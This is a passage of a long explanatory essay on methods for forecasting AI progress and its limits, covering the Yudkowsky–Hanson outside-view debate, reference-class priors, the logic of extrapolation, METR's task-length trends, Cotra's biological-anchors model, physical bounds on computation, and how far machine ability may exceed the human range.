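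Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. If minds running a million times faster took over the work, he argued, progress should speed up, though he would not say by how much. Extending the old trend would assume that the engineers' thinking speed made no difference.

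In June Yudkowsky had made the point with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*. A character called Plato argues that death must lead back to life, as sleep leads back to waking, because both are cyclical processes. His opponent, Phaecrinon, asks why life is not like a candle, which burns out and does not light again. Both comparisons are outside views, so neither speaker can use the outside view to show that his is better. If they argued about what happens inside a living body, they could at least test their claims.

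Yudkowsky gives Plato some good replies. Plato argues that if a philosopher may call a case exceptional, a software manager may do the same by claiming to have better programmers. He says people should trust detailed models only in fields where such models have succeeded before, such as engineering. He adds that two people who agree about the internal workings may be "coming to agreement on folly".

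Hanson's best answer was that two things can belong to a useful class even if their internal workings differ. An economist can expect a shortage to raise the price of both wheat and taxi rides without knowing how to grow wheat or drive. Hanson thought researchers who study growth had developed abstractions of this kind and tried them on many different events, while Yudkowsky's abstractions were mostly his own. He also doubted that the weak inside view had a good record and wanted systematic data on it. Yudkowsky admitted he could not think of a historical case in which the two methods had clashed.

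Someone who knew about iron could arguably have predicted record tower heights better than someone who extrapolated the trend. But it is easy to find a broken trend in hindsight. To compare the methods fairly, someone would have to list changes in underlying causes as they happen and record each method's predictions before the result is known.

Yudkowsky was right that a trend is a weaker guide once its causes change, but Hanson largely allowed for this by giving a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. Doubts about Hanson's reference class also don't make Yudkowsky's more specific forecast likely. The argument about faster engineers supports faster progress, which Hanson also predicted from his reference class. It doesn't show that a single AI will pull far ahead of everyone else, and Hanson kept asking for an analysis that did.

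Both men also compared only two main routes to machine intelligence: writing its program by hand and copying a human brain in software. Today's language models arrived first and came from neither route, so a reference class built around either one would have left them out.

### Several methods under one name

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained in 2021 that people had stretched the term "outside view" to cover very different methods. It originally meant predicting from a reference class, but people were also using it for extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for a known bias, and distrusting any conclusion that sounds weird. Kokotajlo proposed that people drop the term and name the method they mean. The EA Forum's entry *Inside vs. outside view* records the proposal.

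Evidence for one method may not support another. Flyvbjerg's railway data are good evidence for correcting a railway forecast with the record of other railways, but not for assuming that strange-sounding predictions are usually false. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes a similar objection to Hanson. The planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their projects will take, justifies correcting for that habit, but it doesn't show that growth trends will continue.

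Kokotajlo also criticised the common method of combining an outside-view estimate with an inside-view estimate, using weights chosen by intuition. He said that forecasting tournaments had not shown this to be the best method. Averaging the two also makes the choice of reference class look less important than it is. If the inside view gives 50% and gets half the weight, switching to a class that raises the outside-view estimate from 1% to 20% moves the combined estimate only from 25.5% to 35%.

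### How much the choice of class changes a number

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a method in 2021 that shows how much a forecast depends on the reference class. He called its results "semi-informative priors" because they use only a little information about AI. The forecaster needs to know roughly how long research has gone on without success and how often projects in the chosen class succeed.

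The class determines N, where 1/N is the chance of success in the first year. Each failure suggests that the task is harder than it might have been, so after n years of failure the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). The chance of failing for k more years is the product of the yearly chances of failure:

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + k − 2)/(N + n + k − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + k − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within k years:

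k / (N + n + k − 1)

When N is 2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. That value would be absurd here, because it gives a new field a 50% chance of building human-level AI in its first year. A forecaster needs a reference class to justify a larger N.

Suppose one forecaster picks a class where about one in seven projects succeeds within fifty years, and another picks a class where about one in three does. The rule gives the first forecaster an N of roughly 300 and the second roughly 100. The table shows the results for both after seventy years of failure.

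| Chance of success | N = 300 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Within the first 50 years | 14.3% | 33.6% |
| Within 10 more years, after 70 years of failure | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| The same, if those 10 years contain as much research as the previous 70 | 15.9% | 29.3% |

The second row uses n = 70 and k = 10, so the two classes give 10/379 and 10/179. These differ by a factor of about two, even though the forecasters agree on every fact about AI. Before any failures, the same classes would have given 3.2% and 9.2% for the first ten years, a factor of nearly three. A long history of failure reduces how much the choice of class matters, but seventy years is too short to eliminate the difference.

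In the last row, a trial is a fixed amount of research instead of a calendar year, and k rises to 70. Davidson also tried defining trials by research effort and computing power, because both had grown enormously. In this example, redefining a trial changes the answer more than changing the class does. The numbers illustrate the rule and don't forecast when AI will reach human level. The rule counts a year in which AI learned to write working programs as a failure, the same as a year in which nothing happened.

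### Tests for a class

A good reference class contains cases whose causes resemble those of the new case. Yudkowsky suggested that an outside view works well with a dozen examples that differ from the new case no more than they differ from one another. A forecaster can apply this test by listing what produced the result in each past case and checking whether it will still operate. For example, growing populations and the spread of ideas help explain both the farming and industrial transitions, but they may not matter in the same way if copies of an AI do most of the research.

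The forecaster should also choose the class before seeing the answer it gives, because someone who already has an answer in mind will tend to remember the instances that fit it. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, part of a 2005 exchange with Hanson on the Extropians' mailing list, Yudkowsky said that an outside view means looking up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing. He asked why a forecaster should choose one class of predictions rather than predictions by people whose names end in N. One remedy is for people who don't know the results to propose the classes and for someone else to collect the figures.

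Trying several reasonable reference classes shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice. If they all give a chance between 2% and 6%, the choice matters little to someone deciding whether the event is more likely than not, but more to someone buying insurance against it. Agreement between the classes is weaker evidence when they share most of their cases, just as agreement between species is weaker evidence when the species are related.

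The same test applies to forecasts of how capable minds could be. Machines have far surpassed animals in speed and lifting strength, which suggests that they could far surpass human intelligence too. But engineers have not matched animals' ability to heal or to grow from a single cell. Intelligence could belong to either reference class, and deciding between them requires knowing what limits it. The comparison with running shows that evolution does not always reach the limit of what is possible, but not that it fell short with intelligence.

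### Two ways to avoid an argument

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky complained about a commenter who dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The commenter put the idea in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly been right 0% of the time. Hanson's class of growth transitions gives nearly the opposite answer. Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", since each side can keep responding with a new class without discussing AI.

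Saying that a forecast has no reference class only means that the evidence is thin, which is a reason to widen the range of estimates, not to favour a particular one. A sceptic can misuse the objection to reject any argument for something unprecedented, although the first aeroplane and the first Moon landing were unprecedented too. It can also give an enthusiast an excuse to ignore a discouraging record, such as that of past predictions about AI.

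A claim that a case is exceptional deserves more weight if past cases lacked the supposedly exceptional feature. Managers of late software projects also believed they had good programmers, so the average delay already reflects that belief. But no past growth transition involved researchers who could copy themselves, so the record can't include the effect of copying. Someone who makes such a claim should also explain which way the feature moves the forecast.

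Telling someone "You are anchored" can also explain why they hold a belief without addressing their evidence. Hanson came close to this in 2008 when he predicted that people would make excuses for treating the next transition as an exception. Anyone who then pointed to a real difference seemed to confirm his prediction, and Yudkowsky later said the remark had annoyed him enough to write his dialogue. To support a charge of anchoring, a critic has to name the anchor, estimate how much weight it deserves, and give evidence that the forecaster gave it more.

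Disagreements about reference classes become easier to settle when people say what would change their minds. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said he would be influenced by examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and by important structural differences between the brains of humans and other primates. He also asked people who expect AI soon for concrete models based on the outside view.

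## When extrapolation beyond the data is justified

A record of past cases does not determine the next case, however carefully a forecaster chose the record. Suppose a quantity had the values 1, 2 and 4 in three successive years. It may be doubling every year, or it may follow the curve 1 + t/2 + t²/2, where t is the number of years since the first measurement. Both curves pass through all three points, and they are less than 2% apart midway between the second and third. But doubling gives 1,024 ten years after the first measurement, while the other curve gives 56.

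A fourth measurement would rule out at least one of these curves, but infinitely many others would still fit, because no finite set of points determines a single curve. This is a practical form of the problem of induction, the question of why observed cases should be evidence about unobserved ones. Choosing the simplest curve doesn't solve the problem, because doubling and the quadratic are both simple, and the quantity being measured need not follow either.

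### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003) argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that no general rule can separate good inductions from bad ones. Someone might infer from some samples that all bismuth melts at 271°C, or that all wax melts at 91°C. These inferences have the same form, but chemists rely on the first and would reject the second because of the subject matter. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures of hydrocarbons.

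The fact about elements justifies the inference about bismuth, and Norton calls it the inference's material postulate. Such facts hold only in particular fields, which is why he says "All induction is local". They also have exceptions. Sulphur, for example, comes in several forms with different melting points.

Restricting the general rule to "uniform" classes doesn't repair it, because if the rule can't mention bismuth or wax, "uniform" just means "the sort of class for which the rule works". The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" illustrates the same problem. Something is grue if it is green and examined before some future time T, or blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after T, just as two curves can fit all the data and then diverge.

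"Mind" is probably more like "wax" than like "bismuth", because it covers things made of different materials, by different processes, for different purposes. "Every known mind has trait X" is therefore poor support for "every mind has trait X". Generalisations about narrower classes can be better supported. For example, all copies of one chatbot have the same memorised facts, so testing one copy's memory is as informative as testing a million copies.

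One objection is that people also learned the facts that license extrapolation by induction, since chemists have examined only some samples of some elements. Norton accepts this but replies that each such fact rests on others, in a network that scientists can inspect piece by piece. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) objects instead that the main disputes between theories of induction are about standards and aims, which facts alone can't settle. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about computer chips and still disagree about how much evidence is needed to predict something unprecedented. This second objection seems right, but it doesn't undermine Norton's practical advice to find, before extrapolating, the fact that would make the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones.

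### The extrapolator's circle

Toxicologists test chemicals on rats to learn how they affect people. But to know whether rats are similar enough to people, they seem to need to know already what the chemical does to people, which would make the rat tests unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. Social scientists call the general problem "external validity", as Russo (2009) notes in a review of the book.

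*Models and mechanisms* divides the problem in two. Researchers have to justify extrapolating even though the model and the target differ in ways that affect the result, and they have to show that the model is suitable when they know little about the target. Its answer is comparative process tracing, which Steel's book develops. Researchers work out, step by step, how an effect comes about in the model, then compare the model with the target only at the steps where the two are likely to differ. If any early difference would have to show up at a later step, they need to check only the later step.

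Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on peanuts and maize. It causes liver cancer in rats, but mice resist it. In both animals, the liver turns aflatoxin into a compound that can damage DNA, but mice are much better at disposing of that compound. Human liver cells are more like those of rats at this step. Researchers could therefore tell that rats are the better guide to people without giving aflatoxin to human volunteers.

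Process tracing works less well where nobody knows the steps. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019) examines methods that economists use to predict how a policy tested in one population will work in another. It argues that these methods fall into the extrapolator's circle, because they require so much knowledge of the second population that economists could work out the effect from that population alone. It also doubts that process tracing can avoid this problem in typical economics cases. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* argues that many difficulties in language model research are also questions about the limits of extrapolation.

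Extrapolation to future minds is even harder to justify, because there are none yet to sample. Forecasters can still compare the processes that produce minds, as Karpathy did. Natural selection made animals fear danger, but learning to predict text includes no such step, so fear in animals doesn't justify concluding that a language model will fear danger too.

### Testing for extrapolation

A new combination of familiar traits is harder to recognise as an extrapolation than a record high or low. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2006) proposed a test for extrapolation based on the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points.

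Suppose three known minds have scores for memory and arithmetic of (2, 8), (8, 2) and (3, 3). Their convex hull is a triangle. A new mind with scores of (5, 5) is on its edge, halfway between the first two minds. A mind with scores of (7, 7) is outside, even though known minds have both higher and lower scores on each test. In general, a point is in the hull if it is a weighted average of the data points, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. No such average can reach (7, 7), because each known mind's two scores add up to 10 or less.

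King and Zeng also proved that the further an inference is from the data, the more it depends on the choice of model. Models that fit the data equally well can therefore give different answers, and the data can't be used to choose between them. In *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, King and Zeng applied their methods to studies of democracy and United Nations peacebuilding, and found that many scholars had unknowingly drawn conclusions based more on modelling assumptions than on evidence.

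The test becomes much less useful as the number of traits grows. Suppose a forecaster measures 20 known minds on traits that vary independently. A new mind from the same population has a 19 in 21 chance of falling between the lowest and highest known values on any one trait. The chance of this happening on all traits is 37% for ten traits and about one in 22,000 for a hundred. The chance of being in the convex hull is lower still, since the hull is only part of the box that these ranges define. If there are more traits than minds, the hull is flat, like a sheet of paper in a room, and a new point will almost never land exactly on it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that computing the hull is then useless.

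The same happens with far larger datasets. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues from theory and experiments that new cases almost never fall inside the hull of a dataset with more than 100 dimensions. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that classifying images requires extrapolation even with 64 dimensions, though the extent is "significant yet limited". According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), extrapolation is necessary even when the new cases come from exactly the same source as the old ones.

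Image classifiers nevertheless work well on new photographs, probably because the same kinds of camera and object produced both the old photographs and the new ones. That is a fact about the source of the data rather than its shape. If someone measured enough traits, every newborn baby would also fall outside the hull of all the people who have ever lived, but that doesn't make paediatricians' predictions reckless. The hull test is useful to a forecaster of minds only if it uses a few traits and there is reason to think those traits matter. Otherwise the forecaster can make any new mind look familiar or alien by measuring fewer or more traits.

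### Trends in the length of tasks

Apart from comparison with past cases, forecasters can justify going beyond the data by citing a stable trend, a known mechanism or a proven limit. A trend is a good guide as long as its causes keep working the same way.

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR's researchers estimate how long each of more than a hundred tasks takes a skilled person, then fit a curve for each AI system that relates its chance of success to task length. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

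The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the estimated doubling time depends on the year the trend starts. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019. The table extends each trend from a horizon of 16 hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 275 hours | 4,700 hours |
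| 131 days | 110 hours | 760 hours |
| 196 days | 58 hours | 210 hours |

After one year, the forecasts range from about a week and a half of full-time work to seven weeks. After two years, they range from five weeks to more than two years. All three trends come from the same measurements, so to choose between them a forecaster has to know why growth sped up. It may have sped up because developers began training models to reason at length before answering. If the faster growth came from devoting a larger share of their computing power to this training, it should slow when they can't raise that share much further.

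METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using, so these extrapolations start at the limit of what it could measure. In November 2026 it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's earlier plot as four months, which would take a 16-hour horizon to 128 hours in a year. The article reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

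Errors in the horizons matter less than errors in the growth rate. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Every doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. That error is equivalent to 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of 89 days it would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about 107 days, however far away the date is. An error in the doubling time shifts the date more the further away it is. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could have distorted the doubling time.

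A straight line on METR's graph also does not necessarily mean that ability is improving steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how difficult they were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although each is a tenfold increase.

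Real work may follow a different trend. METR's tasks are well specified, and a computer can usually check the answers. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter horizons. By his account, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest. Four months is a short period, but the criticism is the same as the one about wax: progress on checkable software tasks may not represent progress on work in general.

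The causes of the trend may also be changing in ways that speed it up. Researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found that the company's scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. If they are right, forecasts based on the past rate could be too low. But outsiders can't check the finding properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

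None of these trends shows a ceiling. METR considered fitting a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, but it had seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that with data from only the early part of such a curve, small differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes". For example, if the third of the three values at the start of this section were 3.9 instead of 4, the logistic curve through them would level off at 40. If it were 3.8, the curve would level off at 20. With the actual value of 4, there is no ceiling.

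The trend may not be able to continue indefinitely, even though no ceiling is visible. If a 16-hour horizon doubled every 89 days for ten years, it would reach about four billion years. No person could do a task that long, so nobody could measure it, and the figure isn't useful for estimating how capable a mind can be.

### Computing power and the brain

A forecaster who knows how something works can sometimes predict cases that no trend covers. The failure condition is that one step in the mechanism is missing, or works differently outside the range where people have checked it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the most influential AI forecast of this kind. It used biological anchors, which are quantities from biology that serve as deliberate reference points, to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive. The argument had four main premises:

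1. Developers could build transformative AI with roughly the existing methods if they had enough computation to train it.
2. Biology gives a rough idea of how much is enough. Cotra's anchors included the computing power of a human brain and all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution.
3. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed, at a fairly steady rate.
4. Computation becomes cheaper and developers spend more on it, at rates that past data and planned investment can suggest.

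The forecast date is when developers can first afford the computation they need. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the debate, gives Cotra's results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022, Cotra moved her central estimate to 2040. By November 2026, when she was working at METR, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) had quoted her as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

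A simplified version shows which premises the date depends on most. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. Suppose transformative AI would need 10³⁵ with the methods of that year, a trillion times as many. If effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a factor of g a year, the wait in years is:

12 / log₁₀(g)

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that Cotra's assumptions implied a g of about 3.6, while the real figure was about 10.7. The formula gives a wait of about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster. If the estimate of 10³⁵ were ten times too low, the wait would be only 1.8 years longer at the slower rate and one year longer at the faster. The growth rate mattered more than the strange biological anchors, which people argued about most.

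Most of the error in the growth rate came from the third premise. Cotra expected better algorithms to make computation about 30% more effective each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Her main source was a study of the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. That amount had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Later research found that the rate can vary tenfold between tasks, because researchers have already found the easy improvements on easy tasks. Nothing justified extrapolating from an image classifier to the most advanced language models.

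Anchoring is a poor explanation for this error. Cotra described the published halving times as "anchoring points", but she adjusted them in the wrong direction. She lengthened the halving time because she thought that progress on narrow benchmarks would overstate progress on a broader goal. Had she kept the 16 months, her estimate would still have been too low, but closer to the truth.

Yudkowsky had criticized the whole approach, not just its numbers. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with an imagined conversation with Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted strong AI for about 2010. In Yudkowsky's view, knowing how much computation a brain or evolution used is very little help in estimating how much a differently designed machine needs, just as nobody in 1890 could have worked out an aeroplane's fuel consumption from what pigeons eat. He also expected researchers to discover new methods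 that would make the calculation irrelevant.

One reply was that the anchors set a rough upper bound. If existing methods would succeed with a given amount of computation, the discovery of better ones could only bring the date forward. That is a reasonable use of an anchor, but anyone who thinks better methods are likely should put their central estimate earlier than the bound. And if existing methods would fail with any affordable amount of computation, the anchors don't provide even an upper bound.

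The retrospective judges that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had happened by 2026, and that progress had mostly come from more computation, as Cotra's model assumed. It credits Yudkowsky with a separate argument, that the 2050s were too late an estimate because either existing methods would succeed sooner or researchers would find new ones. It also credits the pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist with noticing that a complicated model can depend heavily on one or two poorly researched numbers.

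With the corrected growth rates, a later version of the model by Tom Davidson gives a date of 2030, close to what many people in the field now expect. This shows the model responds sensibly to better data. The agreement doesn't confirm the biological anchors, because it is only agreement with other forecasts, and Cotra's work influenced some of the people who made them. Nobody will know how much computation such an AI needs until one exists.

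A long chain of premises also deserves less confidence than any single premise in it. If four independent premises each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. If a premise is false, the predicted event could come earlier or later than forecast, which is a reason to consider other models rather than simply push the date back.

### What physics rules out

A proven limit is the strongest ground for a claim about minds no one has observed, because it applies to every design that meets its assumptions. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine at that temperature running on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, can therefore erase at most about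 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Landauer's limit doesn't apply to a machine that erases no information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle do any calculation in reversible steps, without erasing information along the way. Anyone who treated the limit as a ceiling on all computation would have overlooked its assumption that information is erased. When arguments from proven limits fail, it is usually because they overlook an assumption in this way.

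Other limits have fewer exceptions but are too loose to help. Quantum mechanics restricts how fast a system with a given amount of energy can move from one distinct state to another. In 2000 Seth Lloyd used this to calculate that one kilogram of matter, with all its mass converted to energy, could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Even the largest AI data centres, which weigh thousands of tonnes, are more than 25 orders of magnitude short of that, so the bound excludes almost nothing anyone expects engineers to build.

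We could infer little about ability from even a tight bound on computation, because the relation between the two differs from task to task. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. A mind with measurements a million times as precise, and all the computation needed to use them, could forecast only about 40 days further ahead, since a million is about 20 doublings. In other tasks, a good idea can replace a vast amount of computation. Adding up the whole numbers from one to a billion takes almost a billion additions one at a time, but someone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can do it in three steps.

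Stronger limits on ability come from the tasks themselves. Neither player can force a win at noughts and crosses, so no superintelligence could reliably beat a child who has learned to play it perfectly. No mind can correctly predict the tosses of a truly random fair coin more than half the time in the long run. Nobody has proved a comparable limit for open-ended abilities such as designing drugs or doing science. Physics allows minds that compute far more than any known one, but we can't tell from physics how much better they would be at such work.

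### How wide a forecast should be, and where to centre it

A forecast's range should widen with distance from the data, and faster than most simple models suggest. In forecasts of METR's task lengths, uncertainty about the current horizon contributes the same factor at every date, but disagreement about the growth rate compounds each year. After one year, the fastest of the three trends gives a horizon 4.7 times as long as the slowest does. The ratio is 22 after two years and 105 after three.

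This still assumes that one of the three trends will continue. If the causes of a trend have a 10% chance of changing each year, the chance that they have changed is 41% after five years and 65% after ten. A ten-year forecast therefore has to depend mostly on what would happen if the trend broke, which the trend itself contains no information about.

The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out a related fault in Cotra's model. It used single values for important quantities, including the rate of algorithmic progress, when it should have used distributions that changed over time. This made the forecast look more certain than it was. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those the typical forecaster now expects.

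A forecaster who widens the range must still choose a centre. One who claims to have no idea how long the horizon will be might treat every length from 1 hour to 10,000 hours as equally likely, which puts the median at about 5,000 hours. Another who knows just as little might treat every tenfold increase in that range as equally likely, which puts the median at 100 hours. Each has made a strong assumption without justifying it.

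The choice of median matters even when the range is very wide. Suppose a forecast of the horizon follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The chance that the horizon exceeds 1,000 hours is 2% if the median is 10 hours, 16% if it is 100 and 50% if it is 1,000. A government deciding whether to prepare for systems with horizons that long would act differently in each case.

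People often respond to uncertainty by keeping the central estimate they already had. One version, which the retrospective on Cotra's forecast calls the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", is to argue that because the model might be wrong, nothing unusual will happen. Enthusiasts can make the same mistake by answering every doubt about a trend with the claim that progress might be even faster. Forecasters who defend a central estimate have to say which fact supports it and over what range that fact applies. A trend may be enough to forecast the next year of software tasks. No measured trend extends far enough to forecast how intelligent a mind could be, so that estimate has to come from evidence about what limits particular abilities.

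## Whether human ability is near the ceiling

Until recently, people held the record at almost every intellectual task, and they still hold it at many. The ceiling could be just above those records or far above them. Evidence about the distance comes from what stopped human ability from evolving further and from tasks where machines reached the human level and kept improving.

### The argument from biological limits

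The usual argument that humans are not near the ceiling has three premises:

1. The brain's energy needs, the size of a baby's head at birth and the speed of nerve signals limited how capable a brain could evolve.
2. Those limits do not apply to machines.
3. A mind free of them would be better at tasks that matter.

Good evidence supports two of these limits. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, a heavy burden on ancestors who often went hungry. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 120 metres a second. The limit on birth size is more doubtful. A newborn's head barely fits through its mother's pelvis, but the brain more than triples in weight afterwards, and some biologists think pregnancy ends when it does because the mother can't supply any more energy.

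Even without these limits, evolution would probably not have produced the best possible mind. Natural selection favours more intelligence only while it helps animals leave more descendants, and a talent for algebra did little to help foragers do that. Harmful mutations also arise in every generation, and selection takes time to remove them. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives these mutations as a reason to expect people to differ in ability. If many of them affect the brain, nearly everyone is less intelligent than a human could be without them.

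In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argues that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because they started one about as soon as they were clever enough. There have been only about 400 generations since the first farms for evolution to improve on that. Humans are therefore unlikely to be at the ceiling, unless it happens to be just above what technology requires.

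The biological limits do not apply to machines. For a signal to cross and return within ten milliseconds, a brain with nerve fibres can be at most 60 centimetres wide, while a machine that signals at the speed of light can be 1,500 kilometres wide. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million human brains. Machines have other limits, such as heat and the time it takes to move data between chips, but engineers can often get around those by spending more money.

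We can be much less certain that removing the limits would make a mind better at tasks that matter. An elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, but most of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Among people, a 2015 meta-analysis led by Jakob Pietschnig found a correlation of only 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. Extra size helps only if the brain is well organised, whereas the benefit of extra speed is more obvious. A mind that worked like a person's but a thousand times as fast would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, although a person with enough time might be able to reach all the same ideas.

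In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued, without relying on biology, that human-level AI will probably come from an "extendible" method, one that can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Programming and training are usually extendible, but ordinary human reproduction is not, because parents can't repeat it more carefully and get a cleverer child. The argument assumes that intelligence above the human level is possible, so it can't establish that. Chalmers acknowledged that a limit on intelligence or diminishing returns could stop the process, though he saw no good reason to expect a limit so close to the human level.

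Evidence about human experts shows where a better mind would help. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) divides expertise into recognising patterns and simulating what might happen next. Superforecasters are unusually good at considering the many factors that could make a prediction come true or fail. In one large project, their forecasts of events 300 days away were more accurate than other participants' forecasts of events 100 days away.

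Experience improves judgement only where the world is regular enough to learn from and gives clear feedback. Sotala cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which listed weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters among the professions that perform well, and stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts among those that perform badly. A better brain would not help a stockbroker much if the available information did not predict share prices. Whether a mind free of biological limits would outperform humans therefore depends on the task.

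### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky's best-known claim about the range of human intelligence is that it seems wide only because the minds people deal with socially are all human. *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) contrasts two drawings of a scale of intelligence. The everyday version runs from the "village idiot" at one end to Einstein at the other. In Yudkowsky's version, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right.

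Yudkowsky's main evidence is that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ at most by a few genetic tweaks, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both. He also says that people use their brains inefficiently for science because they evolved to hunt and to argue over the meat. If an important insight takes five minutes, a month of sixteen-hour days has time for 5,760 of them. When Yudkowsky showed his drawing at a 2006 conference, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

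A small difference in design can make a large difference in ability. AI Impacts gives the example of runners, whose bodies are nearly identical in design, yet the fastest can run a mile in about a quarter of the time a mediocre runner takes. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain often has much the same structure as a healthy one. So the similarity of human brains is weak evidence that the human range is narrow. The figure of 5,760 insights is even weaker evidence, because it is a count of the minutes available for having insights, not of the insights a mind could have without new data.

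Hofstadter's objection doesn't settle where the ceiling is either, because Einstein could be far above the village idiot and still far below what is possible. But Yudkowsky's drawing also suggests that AI should pass quickly from the bottom of the human range to the top, and people have measured how long that takes.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts collected dates for several tasks. It generally found that machines took decades to go from a beginner's level to the best human's.

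| Task | Human levels | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to best player | about 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Draughts | respectable amateur to world-class | about 40 years (1952–1994) |
| Go | beginner to best player | over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | beginner to high professional | about 21 years |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | just below expert to expert | about 10 years |
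| Classifying photographs | untrained to trained | 3 years (2012–2015) |

The best data come from chess, where players have Elo ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much as that opponent. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program had a rating of about 800 in 1957, roughly a beginner's level. In 2006 a program reached 2,902, above any human rating before or since. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3,558.

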